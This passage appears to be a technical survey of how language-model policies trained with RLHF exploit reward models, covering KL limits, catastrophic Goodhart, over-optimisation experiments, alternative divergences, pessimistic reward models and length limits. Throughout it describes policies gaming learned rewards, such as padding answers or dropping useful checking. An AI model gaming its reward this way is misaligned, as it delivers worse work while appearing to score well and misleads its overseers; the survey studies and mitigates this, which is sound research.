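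A reward model's accuracy also depends on how much data it is trained on. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Keeping a policy close to the reference model does not help if the reward model is unreliable there too.

### How far a few nats can raise an exploit

A small divergence does not keep rare responses rare. Raising the probability of an exploit from $q$ to $p$, while keeping all other responses in proportion, takes a divergence of

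$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

If the reference model produces an exploit once in a million responses, a KL limit of 1 nat allows the trained policy to produce it up to 9.5% of the time. A limit of 5 nats allows 41%, and a limit of 10 nats allows 76%. Producing the exploit every time would take only 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million.

Ziegler and colleagues used ten nats as their KL target for cheerful story continuations, so the limit is not unusually loose. A set of 100,000 pairs of responses from the reference model would have only an 18% chance of containing the exploit, so the reward model would probably never have learned to penalise it. Gao and colleagues observe more generally that small, well-targeted changes could substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget.

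These figures are worst cases, because training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has sampled it. With 512 responses per batch, a one-in-a-million response appears about once in 2,000 batches. But if milder versions of the exploit also score well, training can approach it gradually, and its rarity no longer protects the policy.

### When rare errors are very large

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has a mean proxy reward above the target. A tail is heavy if the probability of a score above $x$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-ax}$ with $a > 0$. Such a policy's average score can be badly wrong even when 99.9% of its responses are scored accurately, because the errors on the remaining 0.1% can be very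 large.

The proof constructs such a policy. It takes all responses that score above a threshold $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$. These responses score at least $t$ each, so the mean rises by about $c$ or more, however high the threshold. The divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(\text{score} > t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, which doesn't happen with a light tail. The table gives the divergence needed for two ways of raising the mean by at least about 10 points, for a heavy tail and a light one.

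| Probability of a score above $x$ | Score above 1,000, 1% of the time | Score above 1,000,000, 0.001% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $x^{-3}$ (heavy) | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| $e^{-x}$ (light) | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the reward model's errors have a heavy tail but the true reward does not, the policy's true reward is no better than the reference model's in the limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

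Conversely, they prove that with a light tail, any finite KL limit bounds the rise in the mean, and the bound falls to zero as the limit tightens. Applied to the reward model's errors, this makes the argument's third step valid if the limit is tight enough. If the errors and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper bound, the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

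Independence does much of the work here. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution and errors occur only when it lies between −1 and 1, where they have a standard deviation of 2 and average zero. A very high proxy score then almost always comes from an ordinary response with a large error. However high a score one demands, the average true reward of the responses that reach it levels off. (Kwa and colleagues put the limiting value at 0, though the normal tail in fact takes it to 1.)

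To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, which suggests a light tail. Its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best one had a log probability of about −1,340 under the chat model, so using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the mean reward by only 0.026 points.

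This evidence makes the catastrophic case look unlikely for those models, although 16,000 samples would probably miss a one-in-a-million exploit. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist within the limit, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together under a fixed penalty. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL limit with heavy-tailed errors. They argue from a toy model, not a proof, that once exploits supply most of the score, a policy loses little by letting its other responses get worse. Doing so reduces its divergence, which leaves room within the limit for more severe exploits.

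### Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues had already found in 2022 that more optimisation is not always better, contrary to what one would expect if errors were light-tailed and independent. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced the labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-$n$ sampling, and tracked the gold score.

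The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and the starting policy's score set to 0, two curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is not a penalty coefficient. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at four times the peak's divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at 7.4 times the peak's divergence. If the gold score peaked at 20 nats under reinforcement learning, all the improvement would be gone by 148 nats.

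Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats of KL divergence) and confirmed it with an experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero divergence, so it probably fails for very small divergences.

Several results bear on the choice of a limit:

- Larger proxy reward models had smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped.
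- A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it started from a better score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.
- Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. A limit that suits one method therefore says little about the other.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty while training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size. A penalty increased the proxy reward at any given divergence, which fits Ziegler and colleagues' finding that longer training at a fixed divergence earns more reward. The penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence and only made it level off sooner. Gao and colleagues conclude that the penalty's effect resembled early stopping.

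A KL limit can still be useful, since a policy held at the peak keeps its best gold score. But stopping the run there would work equally well, and a developer without a gold model can't tell where the peak is. The peak also moves when the reward model changes, so a limit from an earlier project may be wrong for the next.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their gold model was also a learned reward model with the same design as the proxies. If it shared errors with the proxies, the experiment would have missed any exploit that both overrated.

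They attribute the fall mostly to the policy producing responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model could keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that a reward model's errors are not independent of response quality, because responses with large reward errors tend to have features people dislike.

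Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. It found that the curve used earlier for reinforcement learning fitted win rates with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

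### Later tests of the KL penalty

More recent experiments disagree about how much a penalty helps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-model design with larger models. They trained smaller judges to imitate a gold judge, a 120-billion-parameter language model that scored answers from 0 to 9. They then used a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning first to train 8-billion-parameter Llama policies with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policies showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

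This judge was accurate by the usual test. Its agreement with the gold judge on held-out responses from other models was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The failure therefore supports the idea that accuracy on ordinary responses doesn't carry over to an optimised policy's responses.

It is weaker evidence against a KL limit, because all the penalties may have been loose. In the version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues used, the objective averages both the advantage and the KL term over tokens. Even at a weight of 0.1, a divergence of 0.1 nats per token, or 100 nats over 1,000 tokens, lowers the objective by only 0.01, while the advantages in each group have a standard deviation of 1. If their code also used GRPO's published KL estimator, the penalty would have restrained exploits less than its weight suggests.

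Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, found a large benefit from a KL penalty. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and used a 32-billion-parameter model to compare its summaries with human ones. The starting model won 25.6% of comparisons. After PPO with a KL penalty, the policy won 40.2% and was 9.2 nats from the reference model. Without the penalty, it won 7.2% and was 192.6 nats away. This result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, since stopping the unpenalised run early might also have produced a good policy.

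Ackermann and colleagues come closer to separating the two explanations. When they trained Qwen models to follow general instructions, the penalty helped even though every run used early stopping based on the win rate during training.

| Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

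Early stopping alone evidently did not match the penalty in this setting. Part of the penalty's advantage may come from tuning, because Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength at each size, which gave the penalised runs more chances to do well. GPT-4.1 Nano judged the win rates and also supplied the preferences for the reward model, so the results don't show whether people would agree with its judgements.

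The penalty helped most where hacking was worst. In the paper's school mathematics experiments with a language model as judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. The 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 20.7% without the penalty and 24.2% with it. In the paper's runs with a rule-based reward, the penalty lowered accuracy.

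### Good policies far from the reference model

The last step of the argument is that the policy can improve enough without exceeding the limit. Xu and colleagues tested this by making the reward model pessimistic, so that it gave low scores where there was little evidence. With this model and no KL penalty, the policy won 40.8% of comparisons at a divergence of 114 nats. Adding the penalty reduced the divergence to 11.6 nats and the win rate to 36.0%. A KL limit of 20 nats would have ruled out the better policy, even though that policy wasn't hacking the reward.

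For summaries, the best policy with a KL penalty and an ordinary reward model had a win rate of 40.2%, only 0.6 percentage points less than the unrestricted policy. The gap was wider in a second task, continuing film reviews with positive sentiment. The unrestricted policy scored 98.3% on the measure that had also generated the training preferences, and PPO with a KL penalty scored 91.8%.

A model that already writes tolerable summaries can improve by producing its better ones more often, which adds only a few nats of KL divergence. But learning a new way to solve problems may require responses that the reference model almost never gives. Those responses increase KL divergence by the same amount whether they solve the problem or exploit the reward model.

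### Chi-squared divergence and caps on probability ratios

One repair replaces KL with a measure that reacts more strongly to rare responses. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1.$$

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, while KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. A stricter alternative caps the ratio for every response. In the table, each limit is just high enough for the policy to give only the best tenth of the reference model's responses. The table shows how probable the policy could then make an exploit that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model.

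| Quantity limited | Limit | Highest probability of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.3 nats | 20% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9 | 0.3% |
| Probability ratio | 10 | 0.001% |

Both alternatives therefore repair the step from a small divergence to familiar responses. A chi-squared limit also repairs the step from familiar responses to an accurate average. If $X$ is the reward model's error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

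$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[X] \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \text{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(X)}.$$

If the limit is 9 and the error has a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's responses, optimisation can inflate the average score by at most 3 points. This bound also holds for heavy-tailed errors with finite variance, such as those with the $x^{-3}$ tail above.

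The best policy under a chi-squared penalty of weight $\beta$ is also less extreme. If $\bar r$ is the reference model's mean proxy reward, it is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(1 + \frac{r(y) - \bar r}{2\beta}\right),$$

as long as the bracket is never negative. Probabilities grow in proportion to the reward and not exponentially. The policy's gain in true reward is then exactly the covariance of the proxy and true rewards on the reference model's responses, divided by $2\beta$. A positive correlation, the property that *Correlated Proxies* uses in its definition of hacking, is therefore enough to guarantee an improvement when the penalty is strong enough.

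In the five-response example with $\beta = 0.5$, this policy has a proxy reward of 1.42 and a true reward of 0.88, and gives the exploit 0.6% of the time. The KL-penalised policy with the same proxy reward has a true reward of 0.72 and gives the exploit 3.5% of the time.

A chi-squared limit is hard to apply to long responses. KL adds up over tokens, while one plus the chi-squared divergence multiplies when tokens are independent. A chi-squared divergence of 0.02 per token, or about 0.01 nats of KL, grows to roughly 400 million over 1,000 tokens. A limit of 9 on the whole response would leave the policy almost no room to change each token, and estimates of the divergence from samples would be very noisy.

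Xu and colleagues compared one such method, chi-squared preference optimisation (proposed by Audrey Huang and colleagues in 2024), with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which relies on KL. The chi-squared method won 39.2% of comparisons on summaries, against 38.8% for DPO, and scored 92.8% on film reviews, against 95.0%. Xu and colleagues wrote their own version of the method because the source code was unavailable. Their results show no clear practical advantage for the chi-squared method, despite its theoretical promise.

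### Keeping to supported responses

A developer can also restrict the policy to responses that the reference model or the training data support, without limiting how often it gives each one. In the five-response example, banning responses with a reference probability below 1% removes the exploit. The best remaining policy always gives the padded answer C, with a true reward of 0.8 and a divergence of 1.6 nats. This restriction fixes the second step directly and leaves more room for improvement than a KL limit tight enough to suppress the exploit, but it doesn't correct the reward model's preference for padding.

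For real text, no fixed probability threshold on whole responses would work, because every long response has a tiny probability. The limit has to apply to tokens or to some learned measure of familiarity. A token-level limit can still miss an exploit made of ordinary words in an unusual arrangement. Dai and colleagues' behaviour-supported policy optimisation (2025) is a method of this kind. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes it among the baselines that a different approach, described below, outperforms in most settings.

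### Restraint only where the reward is doubtful

If a developer could tell which scores were doubtful, the policy would need restraint only on the responses with those scores. Suppose that, in the five-response example, a check flags E as doubtful and the KL penalty, with $\beta = 2$, applies only to E. The policy then gives C 99.7% of the time and E 0.3%, for a true reward of 0.80. With the same penalty on every response, it gives E 1.2% of the time, for a true reward of 0.73. Selective restraint mainly repairs the last step, because it stops penalising the policy for moves that the reward model can judge. But if the check missed E, the policy would always give E.

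One common check is disagreement among several reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that it fails when all of them reward the same irrelevant feature, and that training and running several models is expensive. It proposes a check that needs only one. Reward models usually compute the score from a list of numbers, the features, which a final layer weights and adds up. For each response in a group, the method calculates how much those weights would have to change to reverse the sign of the advantage:

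$$\Delta = \frac{|\text{advantage}|}{\text{distance of the response's features from the group's average}}.$$

It then multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of error to guard against. In the earlier group of A, C, D and E, the scores average 2.25, so E's advantage is +3.75 and D's is −2.25 without division by the standard deviation. Suppose E's features are 50 units from the average and D's are 5. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, D's advantage shrinks only to −1.75, but E's becomes −1.25, so the update makes the exploit less likely.

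The method compensates for errors in the reward model without requiring the policy to stay close to the reference. However, its check would rate an exploit as reliable if the exploit had ordinary features and a high score. It also considers errors only in the final layer, because the calculation for the whole reward model took too much memory.

### Repairing the reward model itself

The most direct response to inaccurate scores is to retrain the reward model periodically on fresh comparisons, and Gao and colleagues calculate what this might achieve. If each of $k$ rounds covers an equal share of the distance $d$ and the fitted constants stay the same, the final gold score is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single round, so each doubling of $k$ adds the same amount. They did not test this prediction, and it must fail for very large $k$, where each round is too short for the fitted curve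 to hold.

Xu and colleagues train a pessimistic reward model without new labels. They start with an ordinary reward model, then repeatedly use best-of-64 sampling to find the responses it scores highest and lower those scores relative to the scores of the reference model's responses. A second term in the objective keeps the reward model's predictions consistent with the human comparisons. Training therefore lowers the scores of exploits, which no comparison supports, but not those of good responses when lowering them would contradict the comparisons.

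The experiments above suggest that the pessimistic reward model works well enough to train on summaries without a KL penalty. It also raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2% with best-of-64 sampling. The accompanying theorem offers less assurance, because its error bound grows exponentially with the range of scores. For scores between −6 and 6 and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is over 100 points.

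### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues instead steer the policy directly towards the flatter regions that they credit for the success of reference resets. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks. Their method subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the objective:

$$\max_\phi\ J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights and $J$ for its average proxy reward. Calculating the effect of the second term exactly would be expensive. The program therefore computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. In one of their experiments, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

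The theory links flat regions to accurate scores. If two similar responses have similar true rewards but the reward model scores them very differently, at least one of the scores must be wrong. A policy on a flat peak produces fewer such pairs. However, the proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas text is discrete and the distance between two responses is hard to measure.

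Gradient regularisation did better than a KL penalty in all of these tests.

| Task | Model size | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (win rate) | 0.5B | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| General instructions (win rate) | 1.5B | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| General instructions (win rate) | 3B | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, model as judge (accuracy) | 0.5B | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, model as judge (accuracy) | 1.5B | 55.5% | 67.8% |

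It also helped with the rule-based mathematics reward. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 52.1% without regularisation to 56.2%, and the larger one's from 72.9% to 75.7%. Unregularised training had put too much weight on the easily earned reward for correct formatting.

These models are small. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model could also be wrong across a broad, flat region. The method might then lead the policy into that region, and the falling gradient would wrongly suggest that training was going well. A general preference for longer answers could be such an error, since each added sentence changes the score only a little.

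## Limiting response length

Developers limit response length for two reasons. The first is that reward models tend to give higher scores to long responses whether or not the extra text is useful, a fault called length bias. The second is that every token takes computing time and makes the user wait, which would be a reason to save tokens even if the reward were perfectly accurate. A limit directly reduces computing time and waiting. It also restricts how much length bias can lengthen responses, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the reward model still tends to give higher scores to longer responses within the limit.

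### How much of the reward comes from length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three tasks and measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on open questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions and from 59 to 94 in conversation. They sorted responses from before and after training into 20-token length bands and calculated how much the reward rose within each band. On open questions, this within-band gain was only 2% of the total, so almost all the improvement came from a shift towards longer responses. The share was 53% on technical questions and 27% in conversation.

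Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length and gave the highest reward at a target number of tokens. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time on open questions, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. But length alone doesn't explain the result. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer answers than training on the formula did, yet won only 48% of comparisons. Training on the formula without a KL penalty lowered the win rate to 53%. They suggest that the penalty made the policy add descriptive text instead of repeating itself. The judges were language models and may have had a length bias of their own.

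Several changes to PPO shortened the responses to open questions, but all of them reduced the reward.

| Policy | Mean length (tokens) | Reward | Wins against ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | −0.45 | 42% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230 | 0.25 | 50% |
| KL weight of 0.12 instead of 0.04 | 120 | −0.06 | 45% |
| No updates on long responses | 127 | −0.13 | 48% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 | −0.05 | 49% |

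A direct length penalty worked worse. On two of the three tasks, the reward did not rise. On the conversation task, the penalty cut the average response length from 94 tokens to 72, and the policy won 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) searched more widely, using a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model and GPT-4 as the judge. Because GPT-4 also favours long answers, they counted a setting as better only if it won more often at the same average length. With PPO, they tried KL weights from 0.0025 to 0.02, clipping of the reward at 2, at 4 or not at all, and length penalties from 0.00005 to 0.001 points per token. Larger KL weights prevented excessive growth in length, but they kept the policy close to the starting model and win scores were lower. When they also clipped the reward, the KL weight made little difference. Some clipping values helped, but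 a value of 1 hindered learning with a second training algorithm. Length penalties improved results at a given length. Including learning rates and PPO settings, the PPO grid without length penalties had 324 combinations, and they found no simple rule for choosing among them.

They also measured the bias on human comparisons. An ordinary reward model chose the response that people preferred 86.8% of the time when that response was the longer one, but only 39.3% of the time, worse than chance, when it was the shorter one. Length still grows in more recent training, as in the 2026 runs on legal and finance tasks described earlier, where responses more than doubled in length.

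### A limit on the mean length

Responses can grow even when the reward gives no credit for length. One cause is that GRPO averages each response's update over its tokens, so a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens is penalised only a quarter as much per token as a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) note that this can lead to longer failed responses, and they use a variant of GRPO that removes the averaging.

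*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO and limits the mean response length to $B$ tokens. The Lagrangian implies a linear penalty, proportional to $(L-B)/B$, for a response of $L$ tokens. With a limit of 2,000, this value is 0.5 for a 3,000-token response and −0.5 for a 1,000-token response, which therefore gets a bonus for being short.

That bonus causes trouble in training when all the answers in a group are wrong. Their correctness rewards are equal, so their scores differ only by length. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which cancels the multiplier, so the shortest wrong answer is strongly reinforced however small the multiplier is. When Liu and colleagues used the linear cost on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with a limit of 550 tokens, the mean length fell below 10 tokens and accuracy during training dropped from 40% to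 8%. The model later recovered, and its final accuracy was almost the same as with their own method.

LACONIC removes the bonus. One training step goes as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, and a checker gives each answer a reward $r$ of 1 or 0.
2. Each answer gets a clipped cost, $c = \max\big((L-B)/B,\ 0\big)$, so all answers within the limit cost nothing.
3. GRPO calculates advantages from $r - \lambda c$ and updates the policy.
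4. The multiplier moves according to the batch's mean length $\bar L$, with a step size $\eta$ and a ceiling $\Lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta\,(\bar L/B - 1),\ 0,\ \Lambda\big).$$

The ceiling stops a high multiplier from making a wrong short answer score better than a correct long one. A wrong answer within the limit scores 0, and a correct answer over the limit scores $1 - \lambda(L-B)/B$. The second score is positive if $\lambda < B/(L-B)$. If training cuts every response off at $L_{\max}$ tokens, the strictest case is an answer of that length, which gives

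$$\Lambda = \frac{B}{L_{\max}-B}.$$

With a limit of 2,000 tokens and a cut-off of 4,000, the multiplier's ceiling is 1. At a multiplier of 0.8, a correct 3,000-token answer scores 0.6. At a multiplier of 1, a correct 4,000-token answer scores the same as a wrong short one. The ceiling keeps correct answers from scoring below wrong short ones, but training will not enforce a limit that needs a higher multiplier.

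### What LACONIC achieved

The main experiment started from DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model already trained to reason about mathematics. The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Limit (tokens) | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.06% | 5,176 |
| Plain GRPO | – | 48.40% | 3,484 |
| LACONIC | 2,000 | 50.28% | 2,462 |
| LACONIC | 1,500 | 48.33% | 2,119 |
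| LACONIC | 1,000 | 47.05% | 1,643 |
| Fixed multiplier of 0.01 | 1,000 | 45.58% | 2,897 |
| Fixed multiplier of 0.05 | 1,000 | 41.53% | 1,528 |

With a limit of 2,000, the model used 52% fewer tokens and its average accuracy fell by 0.78 percentage points. Some of the reduction in tokens came from the cut-off of about 4,000 tokens during training, since plain GRPO had the same cut-off and also shortened the answers. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points on the AIME competition problems and by 3.0 on Olympiad problems, the two benchmarks where the original model wrote the longest answers, but rose by 4.1 on Minerva.

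Test answers averaged more than 2,000 tokens because the limit applied to the training questions. The average was 3,976 tokens on AIME and 1,556 on the MATH benchmark. A limit on the mean therefore holds only when the mix of questions is similar to the one in training.

In theory, some fixed penalty should do as well as the adaptive multiplier, but none of the three that Liu and colleagues tried did, although a finer search might have narrowed the gap. The step size mattered little, as accuracy stayed between 47.6% and 48.3% when they varied it tenfold. The loss of accuracy was larger on an 8-billion-parameter model with a limit of 1,000 tokens. There, LACONIC cut length by 46% compared with plain GRPO, and accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.2%.

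The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Under idealised training, clipping the cost loses at most $\lambda C^*$ in accuracy, where $\lambda$ is the final multiplier and $C^*$ is the mean clipped cost of the best policy within the limit. If $\lambda$ were 0.05 and $C^*$ were 0.2, the loss would be at most one percentage point. But $C^*$ isn't known in advance, and the general bound is $B/L_{\max}$, where $B$ is the length limit and $L_{\max}$ is the cut-off. With a limit of 2,000 tokens and a cut-off of 4,000, the policy could be up to 50 percentage points less accurate than the best one. Liu and colleagues call the bound conservative and often loose. A cut-off of 32,000 tokens would tighten it to about 6 points, but it would also lower the ceiling on $\lambda$ to 0.067, which might be too low to enforce the limit. The proof assumes that the ceiling is high enough.

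*LEASH* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) uses a similar primal-dual method to keep responses near a target length. It reduced reasoning length by 60% on models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters while keeping performance competitive. The tests included mathematics, coding and instruction following, which suggests that brevity learned on one kind of task can carry over to others.

### Questions that need a long answer

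An average limit is attractive mainly because the policy can use tokens saved on easy questions for hard ones. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. A correct answer to an easy question takes 500 tokens, or 1,900 with needless checking, and the policy initially gives the longer version. A correct answer to a hard question takes 3,400 tokens, and a wrong guess takes 500. The table compares four ways of applying a limit of 2,000 tokens.

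| Limit | Easy answers | Hard answers | Mean length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, linear cost | 500 tokens | 3,400 tokens | 1,950 | 100% |
| Average, clipped cost, ceiling of 1 | 1,900 tokens | 3,400 tokens | 2,650 | 100% |
| Average, clipped cost, no ceiling | 1,900 tokens | 3,400 tokens for 55%, guesses for the rest | 2,000 | 78% |
| Every response | 1,900 tokens | guesses | 1,200 | 50% |

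A limit on every response makes the hard questions impossible to answer. An average limit with the linear cost solves the problem, because even a small multiplier makes the policy drop the needless checking. The clipped cost gives it no reason to do so, since 1,900 tokens are already within the limit. That cost penalises only the answers to hard questions, and the policy gives up on those only if the multiplier reaches 1.43. The ceiling keeps the multiplier below that value, so the answers stay correct and the policy breaks the limit. In practice, the same network writes both kinds of answer, so training it to shorten long answers probably shortens the short ones too.

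The ceiling also protects hard questions less than it seems to. For example, a group of eight answers might contain one correct answer of 3,900 tokens, four short wrong answers and three wrong answers of 4,000 tokens. With a limit of 2,000 tokens and a multiplier of 0.9, these score 0.145, 0 and −0.9 respectively, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages of +1.03, +0.71 and −1.28. The correct answer ranks first, as intended, but training also reinforces the four short wrong ones.

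Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, avoid this by reversing the problem and minimising length subject to a minimum accuracy of 80% for each question. Every question starts with a cut-off of 16,000 tokens. If the model got the question right at least 80% of the time in the previous pass through the data, the cut-off falls by the difference between the longest correct answer and the median one. For example, if the correct answers took 600, 800, 1,000, 1,400 and 2,000 tokens, the cut-off falls by 1,000. If accuracy is below 80%, the cut-off returns to 16,000.

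This rule replaces a gradually changing multiplier with two extremes, and questions the model often gets wrong always keep their full allowance. Gao and colleagues report that it shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 65% and raised accuracy by 15%, averaged over five benchmarks. The method also worked on logic and science questions and on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It needs a reliable check of correctness, so it would be hard to use on open questions.

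### One budget for several problems

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, limit the total length of several answers. They put three mathematics problems in one prompt, allow 5,120 tokens for all three, and reward both the share of correct answers and correct formatting. The reward does not penalise length within the budget, but a long first answer can leave too little room for the third. If one problem needs 4,000 tokens, the other two must share 1,120. To limit this risk, they give every group a similar average difficulty and randomise the order of the problems.

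After this training, the models also wrote shorter answers to single problems. A 4-billion-parameter model used 16% to 32% fewer tokens and became more accurate on all five benchmarks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model used 40% to 63% fewer tokens, and became more accurate on three benchmarks and less accurate on two. The largest changes in accuracy were on AIME 2025, where the larger model gained 13.3 points and the smaller one lost 6.7. That exam has only 30 questions, so the larger model's gain amounts to four questions and the smaller model's loss to two.

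Yang and colleagues, whose training collapsed under length penalties, argue that budgets are fundamentally better. LACONIC's results give reason to doubt this general claim, because training with its penalty was stable once the cost was clipped. The shared budget also limits length only during training. Given one AIME problem at a time, the 4-billion-parameter model still wrote 17,498 tokens on average, more than three times the budget it had for three problems.

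### How often an agent overspends

When an agent uses tools, its limit covers many turns, and different users may set different limits. Comparing the agent's average use with the average limit is therefore misleading. If half the tasks allow 10 steps and half allow 30, an agent that always takes 15 is below the average limit of 20 but exceeds the limit on every 10-step task.

Lamb and colleagues therefore limit overspending at each budget $b$ to a fraction $\delta$ of attempts:

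$$P(\text{spending} > b) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } b.$$

The prompt includes the budget, and after every turn the agent sees how much remains. Each budget has its own multiplier, which training subtracts from the reward of every attempt that exceeds that budget. The multiplier cannot exceed 1, so a success that exceeds the budget never scores below a failure within it. LACONIC's ceiling gives the same protection.

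They compared this rule with nine others on 4- and 9-billion-parameter Qwen models, with budgets for steps, tokens or calls to other software. For each rule, they calculated how far its rate of success within budget fell short of the best rule's, averaged over all budgets. The shortfall was 7.46 percentage points for the learned price alone and 3.33 for a much simpler rule that gives zero reward to any attempt that exceeds the budget. Adding a penalty for the amount of excess to the learned price reduced the shortfall to 2.92, the lowest of all.

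One explanation is that the flat penalty for exceeding the budget cancels out when every attempt in a group exceeds it, while the added penalty still separates small overruns from large ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the zero-reward rule has the same weakness and did better. Most comparisons used a single training run, so the difference between 2.92 and 3.33 may be noise. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that capping the flat penalty means training may miss the target rate, and that enforcing a strict budget still requires cutting responses off when the model is used.

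### Meeting the limit by leaving things out

A token limit constrains a response's length without measuring its usefulness to the reader. If a student asks how to solve an equation, a 300-token worked solution and a 10-token bare answer earn the same reward from a checker that reads only the final result. With a linear length penalty, any positive multiplier makes training favour the bare answer. With a clipped penalty that is zero up to a limit of 500 tokens, the two responses score equally, so there is no pressure to drop the explanation. With a limit of 200 tokens, the worked solution is penalised again, and dropping the explanation doesn't reduce the checker's reward.

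It can be hard to tell useful text from waste. Yang and colleagues report that their models stopped rechecking their work, which cut token use by up to 92% on individual problems. They describe the missing text as redundant, but the smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 91.4% to 87.6%, so some of the checking may have been useful.

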